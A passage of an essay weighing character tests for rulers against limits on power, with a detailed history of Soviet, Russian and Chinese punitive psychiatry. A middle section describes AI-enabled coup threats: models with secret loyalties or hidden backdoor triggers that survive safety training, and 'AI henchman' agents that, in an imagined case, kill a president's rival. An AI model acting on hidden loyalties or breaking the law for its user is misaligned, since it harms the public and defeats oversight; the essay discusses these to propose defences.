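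Both definitions are more than insults, but both would be dangerous in the hands of an official. To apply Cassam's, the official must first decide which ideals are perverted, and Calhoun would readily have said that the abolitionists' were. To apply Katsafanas's, he must judge whether a stranger's convictions are holding her personality together, which leaves as much room for bias as anything Szasz criticised. A careful definition does make it easier to prove afterwards that a label was wrong, but the proof may come too late. Cassam's defence of Garrison relies on a historian who wrote more than a century after the campaign against slavery, whereas a candidate for parliament would need to clear her name before polling day.

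### Fanaticism and liberal states

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their certainty, hatred and readiness for violence, whatever their cause, so John Brown would probably qualify, while Garrison, a pacifist, would not. This distinction is sensible in a study of political violence, but a government that made it an official category could easily stretch it. Althaus and his co-authors believe that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views, and they place religious traditionalists and "hyper-partisan activists" in a vast middle ground between fanaticism and benevolence. A government could include those activists by broadening the definition only slightly.

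The essayists see part of this problem. They ask what counts as intolerable, "and according to whom?", when discussing who should have a say in governing a world with very advanced AI. Ideally they would screen staff at leading AI companies and the relevant officials, but they consider most existing tests almost useless and doubt that companies or the American government would adopt impartial ones. A government that refused an impartial test might still welcome a biased one.

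Several commenters thought the essay overlooked violence by liberal states. It does cover some, and attributes less than 3 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies. But a tally by type of regime may miss killings that a democracy encouraged and another government carried out, as in Indonesia. When those massacres were discussed, the person replying on the essay's behalf readily added other American misdeeds, including support for coups in Iran and Chile, but described them as cases where liberal democracies failed to live up to their principles. One liberal reader answered that communists have condemned Stalinism in communist terms too. He thought liberals were too quick to treat their own side's crimes as lapses and communist crimes as the natural product of communism.

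The reply was that the two systems differ. American officials had to hide their Cold War operations from Congress and the public because those operations broke the system's own rules, and the government eventually declassified the documents. One-party rule, however, is part of the design of Marxism-Leninism. The distinction is fair, but it is an argument for a free press and independent courts, and lends little support to an official label. The exposure also came too late to help those who had died. Another reader compared anti-communist purges to witch hunts, and suggested that people who fight a great evil in the name of freedom may find it especially hard to notice their own fanaticism. This could happen to the assessors too, and the essay concedes that even effective altruism might become fanatical.

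### What would weaken the argument

The capture argument is a prediction, so a good enough record could count against it. The best evidence would be a measure that stayed in force for decades while rival parties took turns in government, without any party using it against the others. The measure would have to be strong enough to be worth capturing, and outsiders would need to see how often members of each party failed it.

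Ten changes of government in one country without partisan use of the labels would be only limited evidence that the risk is low. Even if each change had a 26 per cent chance of leading to such use, a country would have a record like that about one time in twenty. A hundred changes without partisan use, spread over several countries, would be much stronger evidence and would make even a 3 per cent chance hard to believe.

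## The case for limiting power whoever holds it

Advocates of limited power want safeguards in place before anyone knows whether governments will misuse a label such as "malevolent". They assume that a bad ruler will eventually take office, and they want to design every office so that such a ruler can do little harm.

### Madison and Popper

James Madison, later US president, made the classic case for limiting power in *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution. If men were angels, he wrote, they would need no government, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since neither is true, he argued, a constitution must first give the government enough power to control the people, and then oblige it to control itself. Madison regarded elections as the main control, but believed experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

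Madison's precaution was to set officials' ambitions against one another. Suppose a president wants a newspaper editor in prison. He needs a prosecutor to bring the charge and a judge to convict. Even a vain and lazy judge has a selfish reason to resist, because if he lets the president dictate verdicts, he loses the power that makes his post worth having. This self-interest makes up for what Madison called "the defect of better motives". The method works only while officials' interests differ. If one party controls the presidency, the legislature and the appointment of judges, the judge may care more about promotion than about the independence of his court.

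Madison still wanted to find good rulers. Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51* points out that in an earlier essay he had hoped a large republic would elect the people most devoted to the public interest. By *Federalist 51* he admitted that ambition might corrupt even the best of them. This is a problem for any test of character, because assessors examine candidates before power has had time to change them.

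The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand during the Second World War, and called it part of his war effort. He thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule. Plato answered that the best should, which Popper calls simple and naive in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an essay in The Economist. In a passage that appears in *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'*, he asks instead how to build institutions under which "even incompetent and dishonest rulers cannot do too much harm". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that classicists found real errors in his reading of Plato, but his question makes sense whatever Plato meant.

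A personality test for leaders is a cautious answer to Plato's question of who should rule, since it tries only to settle who should not. Popper's objection still applies. *Who Should Decide?* (2010) summarises it as the difficulty of finding a government whose goodness and wisdom we can rely on, and reliable assessors are no easier to find. The United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism and his advice on resisting it* quotes Popper's warning that an authoritarian will generally select people who obey and believe, and so exclude those who doubt. Under such a ruler, a panel set up to identify callous people might end up identifying disobedient ones instead.

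Lemieux (2018) argues that the state should have so little power that even the worst person could do little damage with it. He writes that Hitler would have done little evil at the head of the United States Steel Corporation.

### Why such rules are harder to abuse

Suppose the republic abolishes its Fitness Board and adopts three rules instead. Nobody may be president for more than eight years. Ministers may not order arrests. An emergency decree lapses after thirty days unless two thirds of parliament vote to renew it.

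Each rule depends on an office and an act that outsiders can check. To use the eight-year limit against Irena Vos, the opposition lawyer whom the Board excluded, the government would have to claim that she had already been president. The Board only had to find her emotions shallow, and an assessor's politics can shift a psychopathy score by several points.

Limits on power also bind the people who make them. A majority that forbids ministers to order arrests gives up that power itself, but a party that expects to lose an election one day has a selfish reason to support the ban, even while it governs. Creating a Fitness Board, by contrast, gives the majority the right to choose the assessors.

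Even a system built on limits judges people to some extent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, lists several American rules that remove or exclude people. Either house of Congress may expel a member for "disorderly Behaviour", a phrase as vague as "fanatic", although in practice expulsions have involved disloyalty to the government or crimes such as bribery. Felony convictions generally keep people out of the armed forces and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. A government can accuse any critic of disloyalty, but the felony rule at least requires a court's verdict.

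Limits on power also have a drawback that their advocates tend to play down. A decree limited to thirty days may expire during an epidemic, and a state too weak to hurt anyone will also be unable to stop a violent faction from seizing power. Madison held that a government must first be able to control the governed.

### Limits on AI-assisted rulers

A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police officers and civil servants to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. Hadshar warns in *Extreme power concentration* that today's checks and balances were built for a world that runs on human labour. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. With enough capable AI systems, a small group might carry out a project that large without persuading anyone that it was right.

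Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, a summary based largely on their work, describes three routes to seizing power. An AI company's leaders might take control, someone might subvert a country's military AI, or an elected leader might use AI surveillance and policing to crush the opposition. The proposed defences apply to all of these people, whatever their character.

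One defence is to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power. Military systems would refuse to take part in a coup, and several independent people would have to authorise any extreme action. AI companies would monitor how their own staff use AI and restrict access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. They would publish the rules their systems are meant to follow, so that outsiders could look for gaps. A military system would have to judge whether an order is part of a coup. This is easier than judging the general who gives the order, but it is still hard in a disputed election, when each side may accuse the other of staging a coup.

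Another defence is to audit AI systems for secret loyalties. A system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve the public but actually serves one person or group. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have trained models that behaved normally until they met a hidden trigger, and standard safety training did not remove what the trigger set off. Auditors would search for such triggers before a government relied on a system, though Hadshar cautions that even rigorous testing may miss them. An audit is still harder to use for persecution than a test of human character, because engineers chosen by a rival party can examine the same software again and a wrong result does not bar anyone from standing for election.

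The third defence is shared access to the strongest systems. If only the president's office has them, parliament and the courts may be unable to understand what that office is doing. Giving several institutions comparable systems would restore some balance. 80,000 Hours notes that wide distribution carries its own risks. Bostrom's argument about cheap weapons suggests that each additional user might be the one who wants to destroy a city. Sharing a system with ten institutions adds far less of this risk than releasing it to ten million people, but it leaves power more concentrated.

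*Law-Following AI* proposes a broader limit. A law-following AI serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law for him, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its user. In one of the article's imagined cases, a president who is losing an election orders the military's AI hacking agents to kill her rival, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. Human officers might have refused, out of conscience or fear of prison. In another, a prison warden withholds a prisoner's medicine to punish him, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner could sue the warden for damages under American law, but if an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue.

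The article therefore favours testing whether agents obey the law before governments give them sensitive work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that agents must do so even when officials order otherwise. An agent that passed would refuse to fabricate evidence against Vos without needing an opinion about her character or the minister's.

Developers could instead train agents to follow the developers' own moral values. *Law-Following AI* objects that these developers are a tiny and unrepresentative group. In 2024, critics accused Google of building its politics into Gemini after it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers of 1943. Laws have a better claim to bind everyone, at least in a democracy, because elected legislatures pass them and courts settle disputes about what they mean.

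### How limits fail

Lemieux's remark about Hitler shows how much the harm a person does depends on his office, but it leaves out how Hitler expanded the powers of his. He became chancellor in January 1933 under a constitution that limited those powers. Within two months, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, parliament passed an act that let his cabinet make laws without it. The limits did little to restrain him once the people who should have enforced them were too frightened or too sympathetic to do so.

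Hadshar says that established democracies seldom collapse into dictatorship and almost never suffer coups, but she also warns that powerful people might remove safeguards against AI-assisted power grabs when those safeguards become inconvenient. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues more generally for looking at people's minds as well as at institutions, because fanatics can create and change political systems. It attributes 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and another 30 per cent to authoritarian ones, which is good evidence that limits on power save lives while they last. But it counts Nazi Germany as a totalitarian regime, so the democracies' small share of deaths does not reflect German democracy's failure to stop Hitler.

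Officials can also enforce a neutral rule selectively. Suppose a conviction for tax fraud bars people from parliament. The government and the opposition each have a hundred candidates, and a tenth of each group is guilty. If inspectors audit every opposition candidate but only ten of the government's, they will probably bar about ten opponents and one ally. Every conviction would be sound, but the enforcement would still favour the government. A rule based on conduct protects people who have done nothing wrong, but it does little to protect an opponent who committed an offence the government would have overlooked in an ally.

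AI agents that enforced every rule on everyone would remove this discretion but create other problems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Agents would also strictly enforce rules that legislators never meant to apply so strictly. Designers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. And an agent might still teach itself to judge people. If it learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman.

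Whoever interprets the law would gain great power over law-following AI agents. *Law-Following AI* describes a scenario in which one judge changes the behaviour of all of them with a single ruling, and suggests that panels of randomly chosen judges might decide such cases. It leaves open whether an agent in the American executive branch could reject the president's interpretation of the law. If the agent could not, a president with a compliant legal adviser might get it to do much of what he wanted.

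Unjust laws are a harder problem. *Law-Following AI* concedes that under an autocracy, law-following agents could prevent resistance and report dissidents. A parliament that makes it a crime to criticise the government can turn such an agent into an informer without altering its software. Human officials sometimes refuse legal but cruel orders, but an agent that recognised only legal limits would not. The article does not rule out moral reasoning by AI agents or claim that law should be their only constraint. But relying on law was meant to reduce the influence of whoever chooses the agent's morals, and every moral exception restores some of that influence. The proposal is therefore strongest where courts are independent and the opposition can still repeal bad laws.

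### What judging people could add

Althaus and Baumann think promoting democracy and reducing political instability is valuable, but believe many people already work on this. When a reader complained that their essay passed over political reforms too quickly, they replied that they had said little mainly because they knew little about the field. The reader's suggestions included more checks and balances, and elections for parties instead of individual leaders. In Britain, a governing party's members of parliament can replace a prime minister they consider unfit. They are still judging a person, but they don't need a diagnosis, and the prime minister loses only the post.

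Judging people seems most useful where limits on power are weakest. Some jobs, such as handling a deadly virus or writing the rules for a powerful AI system, carry dangerous power that can't be divided very far. Limits on rulers also do little to stop a private person who can build a terrible weapon. Checking applicants for a few such jobs would be of little use to a persecutor, because a critic barred from a virus laboratory can still publish and campaign. Elected office is different, because a persecutor wants to keep opponents out of it.

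Supporters of testing hope it would stop the next Hitler. Suppose that, with limits on power alone, a country has a 10 per cent chance over a century of a ruler who breaks them and commits mass murder, and that a test would halve this to 5 per cent. If governments also used the test to cripple their opponents, some rulers whom voters would have removed might stay long enough to break the limits. If this added more than five percentage points to the risk, the test would make mass murder more likely. If it added less, the remaining reduction in risk would still have to be weighed against the careers of everyone wrongly excluded.

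Nobody knows these numbers, and they would differ between countries. Independent courts make a test safer because Vos can appeal, but they also make it less necessary because they restrain a malevolent president. The main disagreement between the two camps is whether judging people prevents harm that limits on power would miss, and whether that harm is greater than the persecution the judging causes.

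## How Soviet psychiatry treated dissent as illness

Punitive psychiatry is the use of psychiatric diagnosis, confinement or drugs to silence or punish people for political reasons. The Soviet Union practised it systematically from about 1960 until the late 1980s. The two possible explanations have different lessons for tests of malevolence. If a dictatorship ordered doctors to lie, similar abuse is unlikely in a democracy with honest doctors. But if the diagnosis was so loosely defined that honest doctors could apply it to dissidents, honest doctors are a weak safeguard anywhere.

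### The case of General Grigorenko

Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet major general, fell out with the leadership after criticising it in 1961, and by 1965 he had spent about a year in psychiatric confinement. He then took up the cause of the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported to Central Asia and who wanted to go home. In May 1969 he flew to Tashkent, where Tatar activists were facing trial, and the KGB arrested him.

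Soviet political trials were seldom fair, but a defendant could at least speak in court, and the judge had to name an offence and set a term. Slandering the Soviet state carried up to three years, and anti-Soviet agitation up to seven. *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (van Voren, 2011) partly describes how Grigorenko lost most of these protections in stages.

A commission in Tashkent led by Professor Detengov examined him first and found him sane. Officials then quickly flew him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, the country's leading centre for forensic psychiatry, which had a department for political cases. Its psychiatrists declared him mentally ill. In an ordinary trial, the defence could have relied heavily on the contradiction between the two expert reports. In Soviet psychiatry, however, lower institutions had to accept a higher institution's diagnosis,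 and no institution ranked above the Serbsky.

A court in Tashkent heard Grigorenko's case in February 1970 without him present. Van Voren (2016), in *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, notes that regimes of this kind often followed normal legal procedure even when they meant to send someone to hospital. Nobody had to answer Grigorenko's criticisms of the government once the court accepted that they came from mental illness.

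The court sent him to a Special Psychiatric Hospital, a type of institution for "especially dangerous" offenders that often occupied an old prison. He was in the one at Chernyakhovsk, near Kaliningrad, from 1970 to 1973. Decades later a nurse who had worked there praised his intellect, good manners and concern for his family, but she had apparently never wondered why such a man was in hospital.

Unlike a prisoner with a fixed sentence, a psychiatric prisoner was held until doctors decided that he had recovered. Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident who had been a psychiatric prisoner, told American psychiatrists in 1977 that patients had to show repentance to get out. If doctors treated a patient's opinions as symptoms, he could convince them that he had recovered only by giving up those opinions or pretending to. The authorities moved Grigorenko to an ordinary hospital in 1973 and released him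 in June 1974, five years after his arrest.

For others, the open-ended term worked much like a prison sentence. The psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin examined seventeen actual or potential victims for an unofficial commission in Moscow. He noticed that people accused of slandering the state usually stayed in hospital for about three years, and those accused of anti-Soviet agitation for seven or more. The maximum prison terms for these offences were three and seven years. The sample is small, but there is no medical reason for an illness to last longer when the charge is more serious.

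### An illness without psychosis

Most psychiatrists expect schizophrenia at some stage to involve psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations, delusions or badly disordered thinking. Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years, taught that the illness could also begin with mild symptoms and progress only later. A patient with this "sluggish schizophrenia" could lead an almost normal social life. He might seem merely neurotic, or he might have paranoid symptoms, meaning he retained some insight into his condition but overrated his own importance and had grandiose ideas about reforming society. Symptoms could include "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance".

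This theory made the diagnosis very hard to refute. If a man had no hallucinations, psychiatrists could say his illness was at an early stage. Arguing calmly and well did not help him either. In 1987 Marat Vartanyan, a prominent Soviet psychiatrist, told a newspaper that such a patient could be more intelligent and eloquent than the person talking to him, until someone mentioned his favourite subject and his "pathological obsessions" flared up. Vartanyan's colleague Andrei Mukhin said that hospitals held these people for spreading their reformist ideas among the masses.

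Szasz's objection applies here, because a psychiatrist could call a plan for political reform a delusion only by assuming that the Soviet system did not need reforming. The West German psychiatrist Walter von Baeyer judged Grigorenko's case by ordinary psychiatric standards. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* recounts his conclusion that, unlike a paranoid schizophrenic's delusions, the general's views were not "absurd, bizarre, or egocentric".

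Whether patients acted on their opinions also affected their treatment. Semyon Gluzman, a Ukrainian psychiatrist, later collected studies by Serbsky staff. One study recommended an ordinary hospital for patients who had delusions of reform but were not very active and did not act on what they said. Another patient was recommended for a special hospital because of "extreme social dangerousness". A man who only talked about reform could therefore expect milder confinement than one who organised a petition.

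Moscow's psychiatrists also diagnosed schizophrenia loosely in ordinary patients. In the International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia, which the World Health Organization began in the late 1960s, psychiatrists at nine centres interviewed about 1,200 patients in a standard way, and a computer program then classified the patients by fixed rules. Van Voren reports that the program moved Moscow's schizophrenia cases into non-psychotic categories far more often than those from any other centre. In 1986 the Canadian researchers Harold Merskey and Bronislava Shafran reviewed 64 articles in the main Soviet psychiatric journal and similarly concluded that many of the patients described would probably have been diagnosed with depression, anxiety or personality disorder elsewhere.

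The Washington centre in the pilot study also had a broader concept of schizophrenia than most, but the United States had no comparable system for confining dissidents.

The evidence conflicts on whether dissidents met the Soviet diagnostic criteria. In a 1988 Psychiatric Times interview, *Koryagin, Suspicious of Glasnost, Recounts Ongoing Soviet Abuses*, an American psychiatrist said he had assumed that Snezhnevsky had tailored the diagnosis to fit them. Koryagin replied that the political prisoners did not fit it, which suggests that the regime would have obtained its diagnoses whatever the official criteria were. But another psychiatrist, Ada Korotenko, took part in a study of sixty former victims in the mid-1990s and saw both that they had been hospitalized for non-medical reasons and that she could have written the original diagnoses herself, some of which her friends had signed.

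Two competent doctors could easily disagree about whether a patient met a criterion as vague as "perseverance". In Grigorenko's case, two Soviet commissions reached opposite conclusions within months of each other, and the state acted on the one it preferred. The psychopathy checklist has a similar weakness. One of its items is grandiosity, and an examiner might well see that in a retired general who thinks he can reform the Soviet Union.

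### How many people it affected

The most quoted estimate is that psychiatrists diagnosed about a third of all Soviet political prisoners as mentally ill. Robert van Voren, a Dutch human rights campaigner who has worked on the subject for decades, gives this figure in *Is there a resumption of political psychiatry in the former Soviet Union?* (2014). He attributes it to "our data" but does not explain how his organisation selected the prisoners, so it is better treated as an informed estimate than a measurement.

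KGB figures suggest that the estimate is at least plausible. In 1976 KGB officers told their East German colleagues that there had been 124 arrests for slandering the state and anti-Soviet propaganda in 1973 and 89 in 1974, and they described half of the people arrested as mentally ill. This figure is useful evidence of how often the authorities gave their opponents that label, but it is worthless as evidence about their health because the KGB had an obvious motive for calling them mad.

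Counts of individual cases are lower because each covers only part of the practice. A Serbsky associate found that investigators had sent 370 people charged with these two offences to the Serbsky's political department between 1961 and 1996. That figure leaves out dissidents charged with other offences, such as hooliganism, and everyone examined at other institutions. It may also include people who were found sane. Van Voren's organisation held details of over a thousand victims, and in 1990 it published a biographical dictionary of 340 of them and more than 250 psychiatrists.

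From such records he concludes that the authorities hospitalized thousands of dissenters for political reasons. He thinks a much larger group spent shorter periods in hospital after complaining about a local official or behaving unconventionally. Riddle Russia's *Punitive psychiatry in Russia* cites a claim of about two million victims but gives no basis for it. A total that high would have to include a great many people who were not dissidents in any usual sense.

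### Orders and sincere belief

Some of the evidence that the KGB directed psychiatrists is hard to dismiss. In 1971 the director of the psychiatric hospital in Tomsk told his staff to expect a large number of patients between 4 and 7 November, when the country celebrated the revolution. Their papers would carry a special mark, they would be suffering from "paranoid schizophrenia", and the hospital was to accept them all. No honest doctor could have known the diagnosis in advance. Thirty years later Yakov Landau of the Serbsky said on Polish television that the KGB had expected its psychiatrists to do what it asked, "and we knew what they expected".

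Yuri Andropov, who became head of the KGB in 1967, took a personal interest in the use of psychiatry against dissent. In January 1970 he sent the country's leaders a report from the Krasnodar region on dangerous mentally ill people. They included people who had tried to found political parties and someone who had proposed a council to supervise the Politburo. According to the report, the region had 3,785 psychiatric beds but needed to hospitalise 11,000 to 12,000 people. Andropov added that other regions were in a similar position. A former general of the Ukrainian KGB credits Andropov and a few associates with making the abuse systematic. But Van Voren dates the first systematic use to the late 1950s and early 1960s, so Andropov probably expanded an existing practice.

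Yet van Voren believes that most Soviet psychiatrists sincerely thought dissidents were ill. They could not see why else anyone would give up career, family and happiness for an idea. Khrushchev had said publicly in 1959 that people who called for opposition to communism were clearly not normal. The state also made it hard for psychiatrists to learn otherwise. In 1951 an official meeting condemned several leading psychiatrists for following Western theories, and they publicly admitted their "errors". Much of the foreign literature that still arrived went into a closed section of a Moscow library. The state employed every psychiatrist, so a doctor who asked awkward questions risked losing his job.

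Former colleagues have good reason to claim sincerity, but Korotenko's account is more convincing than most because it incriminates her as well as her friends.

Some doctors may have thought they were being kind by sending dissidents to hospital instead of a labour camp. The British psychiatrist John Wing asked whether a person with a slowly developing form of schizophrenia was really responsible for an act likely to bring at least three years in a camp. In the 1940s political prisoners had regarded psychiatric wards as a refuge from the camps. But by 1977, according to Bukovsky, this excuse was "an outright lie and hypocrisy", because the hospitals gave intensive treatment regardless of its harmful effects and held people indefinitely.

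Snezhnevsky's own responsibility is difficult to judge. He helped examine some dissidents, so he knew how psychiatrists were using his theory. Two psychiatrists from his research centre, writing anonymously in the mid-1990s, called him a talented scientist and an "amoral politician". They thought he had carried out the repression and looked the other way to keep his position, but had not designed it.

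The regime bears most of the responsibility, since it made criticism a crime, suppressed rival schools of psychiatry and imprisoned doctors who objected. But the loose diagnosis made dissidents much easier to confine, because the regime did not have to corrupt thousands of doctors. Only a few people at the top had to know what the KGB wanted, and the doctors below them could believe the diagnoses they signed. A test for malevolence could be misused in the same way if one institution controlled the theory, the training of assessors and the appeals.

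### How the abuse came to light and ended

In 1971 Bukovsky smuggled copies of the forensic reports on six dissidents to the West. The World Psychiatric Association, which brings together national psychiatric societies, met in Mexico City that year but took no position because its members wanted fuller documentation. That same year Gluzman, then in his twenties, helped write an unofficial report on General Grigorenko. He could not examine Grigorenko, so he relied on documents and concluded that the general was sane. A Soviet court later sentenced Gluzman to seven years in labour camps and three in exile.

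The association was slow to act. Before a symposium in the Soviet Union in 1973, a West German psychiatrist asked the association's secretary general to help arrange an international examination of the dissidents. He refused, saying that no national society had complained. Thirteen Western participants visited the Serbsky, where they read six dissidents' records and joined in examining one man. They drew no firm conclusion, but Soviet propagandists claimed that they had confirmed the diagnoses.

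In 1977 the World Psychiatric Association adopted a code of ethics and condemned the Soviet abuses by name. The Soviet psychiatrist Anatoly Koryagin published his findings in The Lancet and spent six years in prison for his work. In 1983 the Soviet psychiatric society left the association to avoid expulsion.

Six years later the Soviet government allowed a delegation of about 25 Americans, including psychiatrists and forensic experts, to visit its hospitals. According to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Gets APA, WPA Scrutiny Over Abuse of Psychiatry* (2016), the delegation interviewed 27 current or former patients and learned of false diagnoses and misused drugs. It recommended international diagnostic criteria, lawyers for people facing commitment, and stronger reviews of each case. Soviet psychiatrists disputed some of the conclusions but called the report valuable. Later in 1989 the association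 readmitted the official Soviet society and admitted a separate organisation of dissident psychiatrists.

Van Voren thinks loss of face played an important part in ending the abuse. Appelbaum (2011), in a review of van Voren's book *Cold War in Psychiatry*, gives more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. In his account, it led the government to give up the practice, often against the wishes of leading psychiatrists. The timing supports Appelbaum's view, because Koryagin said in 1987, four years after the Soviet society had left the association, that there were still hundreds of psychiatric political prisoners. Still, the campaign had produced the evidence a reforming government needed.

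Most leaders of Russian psychiatry later withdrew their admission of systematic abuse and referred instead to "individual cases of hyperdiagnosis". In 2021 the World Psychiatric Association congratulated Anatoly Smulevich on his ninetieth birthday and praised his contribution to psychiatry. Van Voren (2021) pointed out in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* that Smulevich had been one of the main researchers on the diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia.

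### Compulsory treatment in wartime Russia

Political cases have become more common again since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In February 2025, van Voren told Reuters that he had documented about 23 a year since the invasion, up from about five a year between 2015 and 2021 (*In Russia dozens of dissenters are held as psychiatric patients*). The human rights group Memorial counted 48 people in compulsory treatment in politically motivated cases at that time. By June 2026, OVD-Info, another Russian rights group, had counted 63 people in such treatment and at least 84 defendants whom courts had ordered into it since 2022 (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Increasingly Uses Forced Psychiatric Treatment to Silence Political Dissent*).

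This is a much smaller share of political cases than in Soviet times. By early 2025 Russia had criminally charged about 1,155 people for opposing the war. Even if all 48 of Memorial's patients were among them, they would make up about 4 per cent, compared with van Voren's estimate of a third for the Soviet period. Some of the patients may be ill. The news outlet Agentstvo counted 86 cases by May 2024 but warned that it could not separate real illness from repression (The Moscow Times, 2024).

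Observers disagree about whether punitive psychiatry has returned to Russia. Mariana Katzarova, the United Nations' special rapporteur on human rights in Russia, said in September 2025 that it had. Two researchers who spent two years studying compulsory treatment for the rights project APUS think the Soviet system has not come back. In *Has Russian punitive psychiatry returned?* (2026), they told Meduza that doctors now mostly work from defendants' existing medical histories and do not invent illnesses. The state has little need to declare its critics insane when it can imprison them, fine them or label them "foreign agents". A prosecutor asked for the well-known activist Oleg Orlov to be sent for treatment, but he was not sent.

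The same researchers describe wards where staff routinely use restraints and forced sedation, and where other inmates serve as orderlies and beat patients. Security officials often decide how harshly a hospital treats a prisoner. Prisoners who appeal a finding of insanity risk having the appeal treated as further evidence of insanity. One of the two researchers sees a steady pattern of repression, while the other thinks the number of patients may have grown only because political prosecutions did. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) reports that new political cases fell to pre-war levels that year, so a continued rise in psychiatric cases would count against the second explanation.

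Some recent diagnoses are of personality disorders rather than schizophrenia, which brings them closer to a test for malevolence. In 2012 examiners found personality disorders in two members of the protest band Pussy Riot, citing their "obstinacy" and "proactive attitude". After Olga Suvorova, a campaigner in Siberia, accused a police officer of assaulting her, investigators charged her with making a false accusation. A doctor reported signs of "mixed personality disorder", including a "fixation on the desire to help other people". A court then sent her to a psychiatric hospital in Krasnoyarsk, where doctors found no disorder and discharged her after three weeks.

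Yekaterina Fatyanova, who ran a small opposition newspaper, was in the same hospital for a month in 2024 because she had published an article against the war. Its doctors found her healthy too. In December a court sentenced her to two years of forced labour for the article.

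## Psychiatric confinement of critics in China and in democracies

Soviet psychiatrists had a diagnosis that fitted reformers, and they worked under a dictatorship that wanted reformers silenced. Chinese police have continued to confine critics under ordinary diagnoses, and often without any diagnosis. Officials in the United States and Germany have also put inconvenient people in psychiatric hospitals, even under laws with much better safeguards. China adopted similar safeguards on paper in 2012, so its record since then gives some idea of what a better law can do on its own.

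### Police hospitals and "political maniacs"

Soviet advisers brought political psychiatry to China in the 1950s, and Mao's followers took it further. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed class enemies from 1966 to 1976, leading psychiatrists taught that a bourgeois outlook caused mental illness. After Mao's death, most of the profession returned to internationally accepted diagnoses. Forensic psychiatrists, who examine criminal suspects, kept a version of the old idea by attributing some people's wrong opinions to mental illness, although they no longer believed that such opinions caused it.

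In April 1987 the Chinese government established a network of police-run hospitals called Ankang, which means "peace and health". According to *Wang Wanxing Speaks Out About China's "Ankang" System* (2006), by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a 1990 official police encyclopedia listed "political maniacs" as one of the three main groups the hospitals had to admit.

Laws usually allow compulsory confinement only if an ill person may harm himself or others, or badly needs treatment. In *Dangerous Minds* (2002), the researcher Robin Munro showed, mainly from Chinese journals and textbooks, that Chinese forensic psychiatrists added political danger to these grounds. The acts they described as dangerous included writing slogans, posting "reactionary" letters, petitioning and going to court. *Political Psychiatry in Post-Mao China and its Origins in the Cultural Revolution* (Munro,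 2002) quotes a case of "political mania" from a textbook, in which a man left his job to study "modern humanism", sent long manuscripts to newspapers, and finally asked foreigners to publish them. Other Chinese psychiatric writers noticed that some protesters signed their real names to posters and did not run away afterwards, and concluded that they lacked an instinct for self-preservation.

Munro's largest set of figures comes from Jia Yicheng, then China's senior forensic psychiatrist, who surveyed studies of 7,699 criminal suspects. About 21 per cent had come to police attention for "counterrevolutionary" speech or action, nearly as many as for murder. The share was 27.5 per cent in the studies that ended by 1976 and about 3 per cent in those from 1981 to 1986, though other local studies put it at 10 to 15 per cent for the 1980s. Munro concluded that the abuse had been more common in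 China than in the Soviet Union. The figures support this only loosely, because they give the share of political suspects among people whom psychiatrists examined and leave out every political suspect who went straight to prison.

The timing of admissions is better evidence of political confinement. Staff at the Ankang hospital in Hangzhou counted 41 political patients between 1978 and 1989, or 7.8 per cent of all admissions. The share was higher in the years of the Democracy Wall and Tiananmen Square protests, at 17.1 per cent in 1978 and 14.6 per cent in 1989. Protests do not make psychosis more common, although they may bring more ill people into contact with the police.

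Wang Wanxing spent most of thirteen years in the Beijing Ankang hospital after staging a one-man demonstration in Tiananmen Square in 1992. The authorities released him in 1999 but took him back three months later, when he announced a press conference about his treatment. He said that he had no lawyer, no hearing and no way to contest the police's view that he was ill. Human Rights Watch (2005) reported, based on his account, that the doctors and nurses were active-duty police officers. When an inmate on the ward choked to death during force-feeding, they recorded the cause of death as a heart attack.

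### The dispute over Munro's evidence

The psychiatrists Sing Lee and Arthur Kleinman (2002), in *Psychiatry in its political and professional contexts*, objected that Munro had relied "entirely on indirect accounts and unconfirmed sources that are clearly biased". Much of the quarrel concerned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the government banned in 1999. Its members practise a form of qigong, a traditional system of exercises and meditation. Lee had interviewed people who became psychotic after practising qigong, and believed the condition was real. He allowed that some Chinese psychiatrists might behave unethically, but not on the Soviet scale. Critics had cited an estimate of 600 practitioners in psychiatric treatment. Lee pointed out that at least 5 per cent of China's 1.3 billion people, or 65 million, practised qigong. Ordinary illness alone would account for far more than 600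 patients in a group that large.

This is a good answer to the number, but it doesn't explain the case reports well. Chinese psychiatrists had written that colleagues should not use the qigong diagnosis for Falun Gong members, and had coined "evil cult-induced mental disorder" instead. In one case that Munro reproduces, police detained a 45-year-old woman who had gone to Beijing to petition. Her listed symptoms were mostly her beliefs and her refusal to give them up after the government condemned them.

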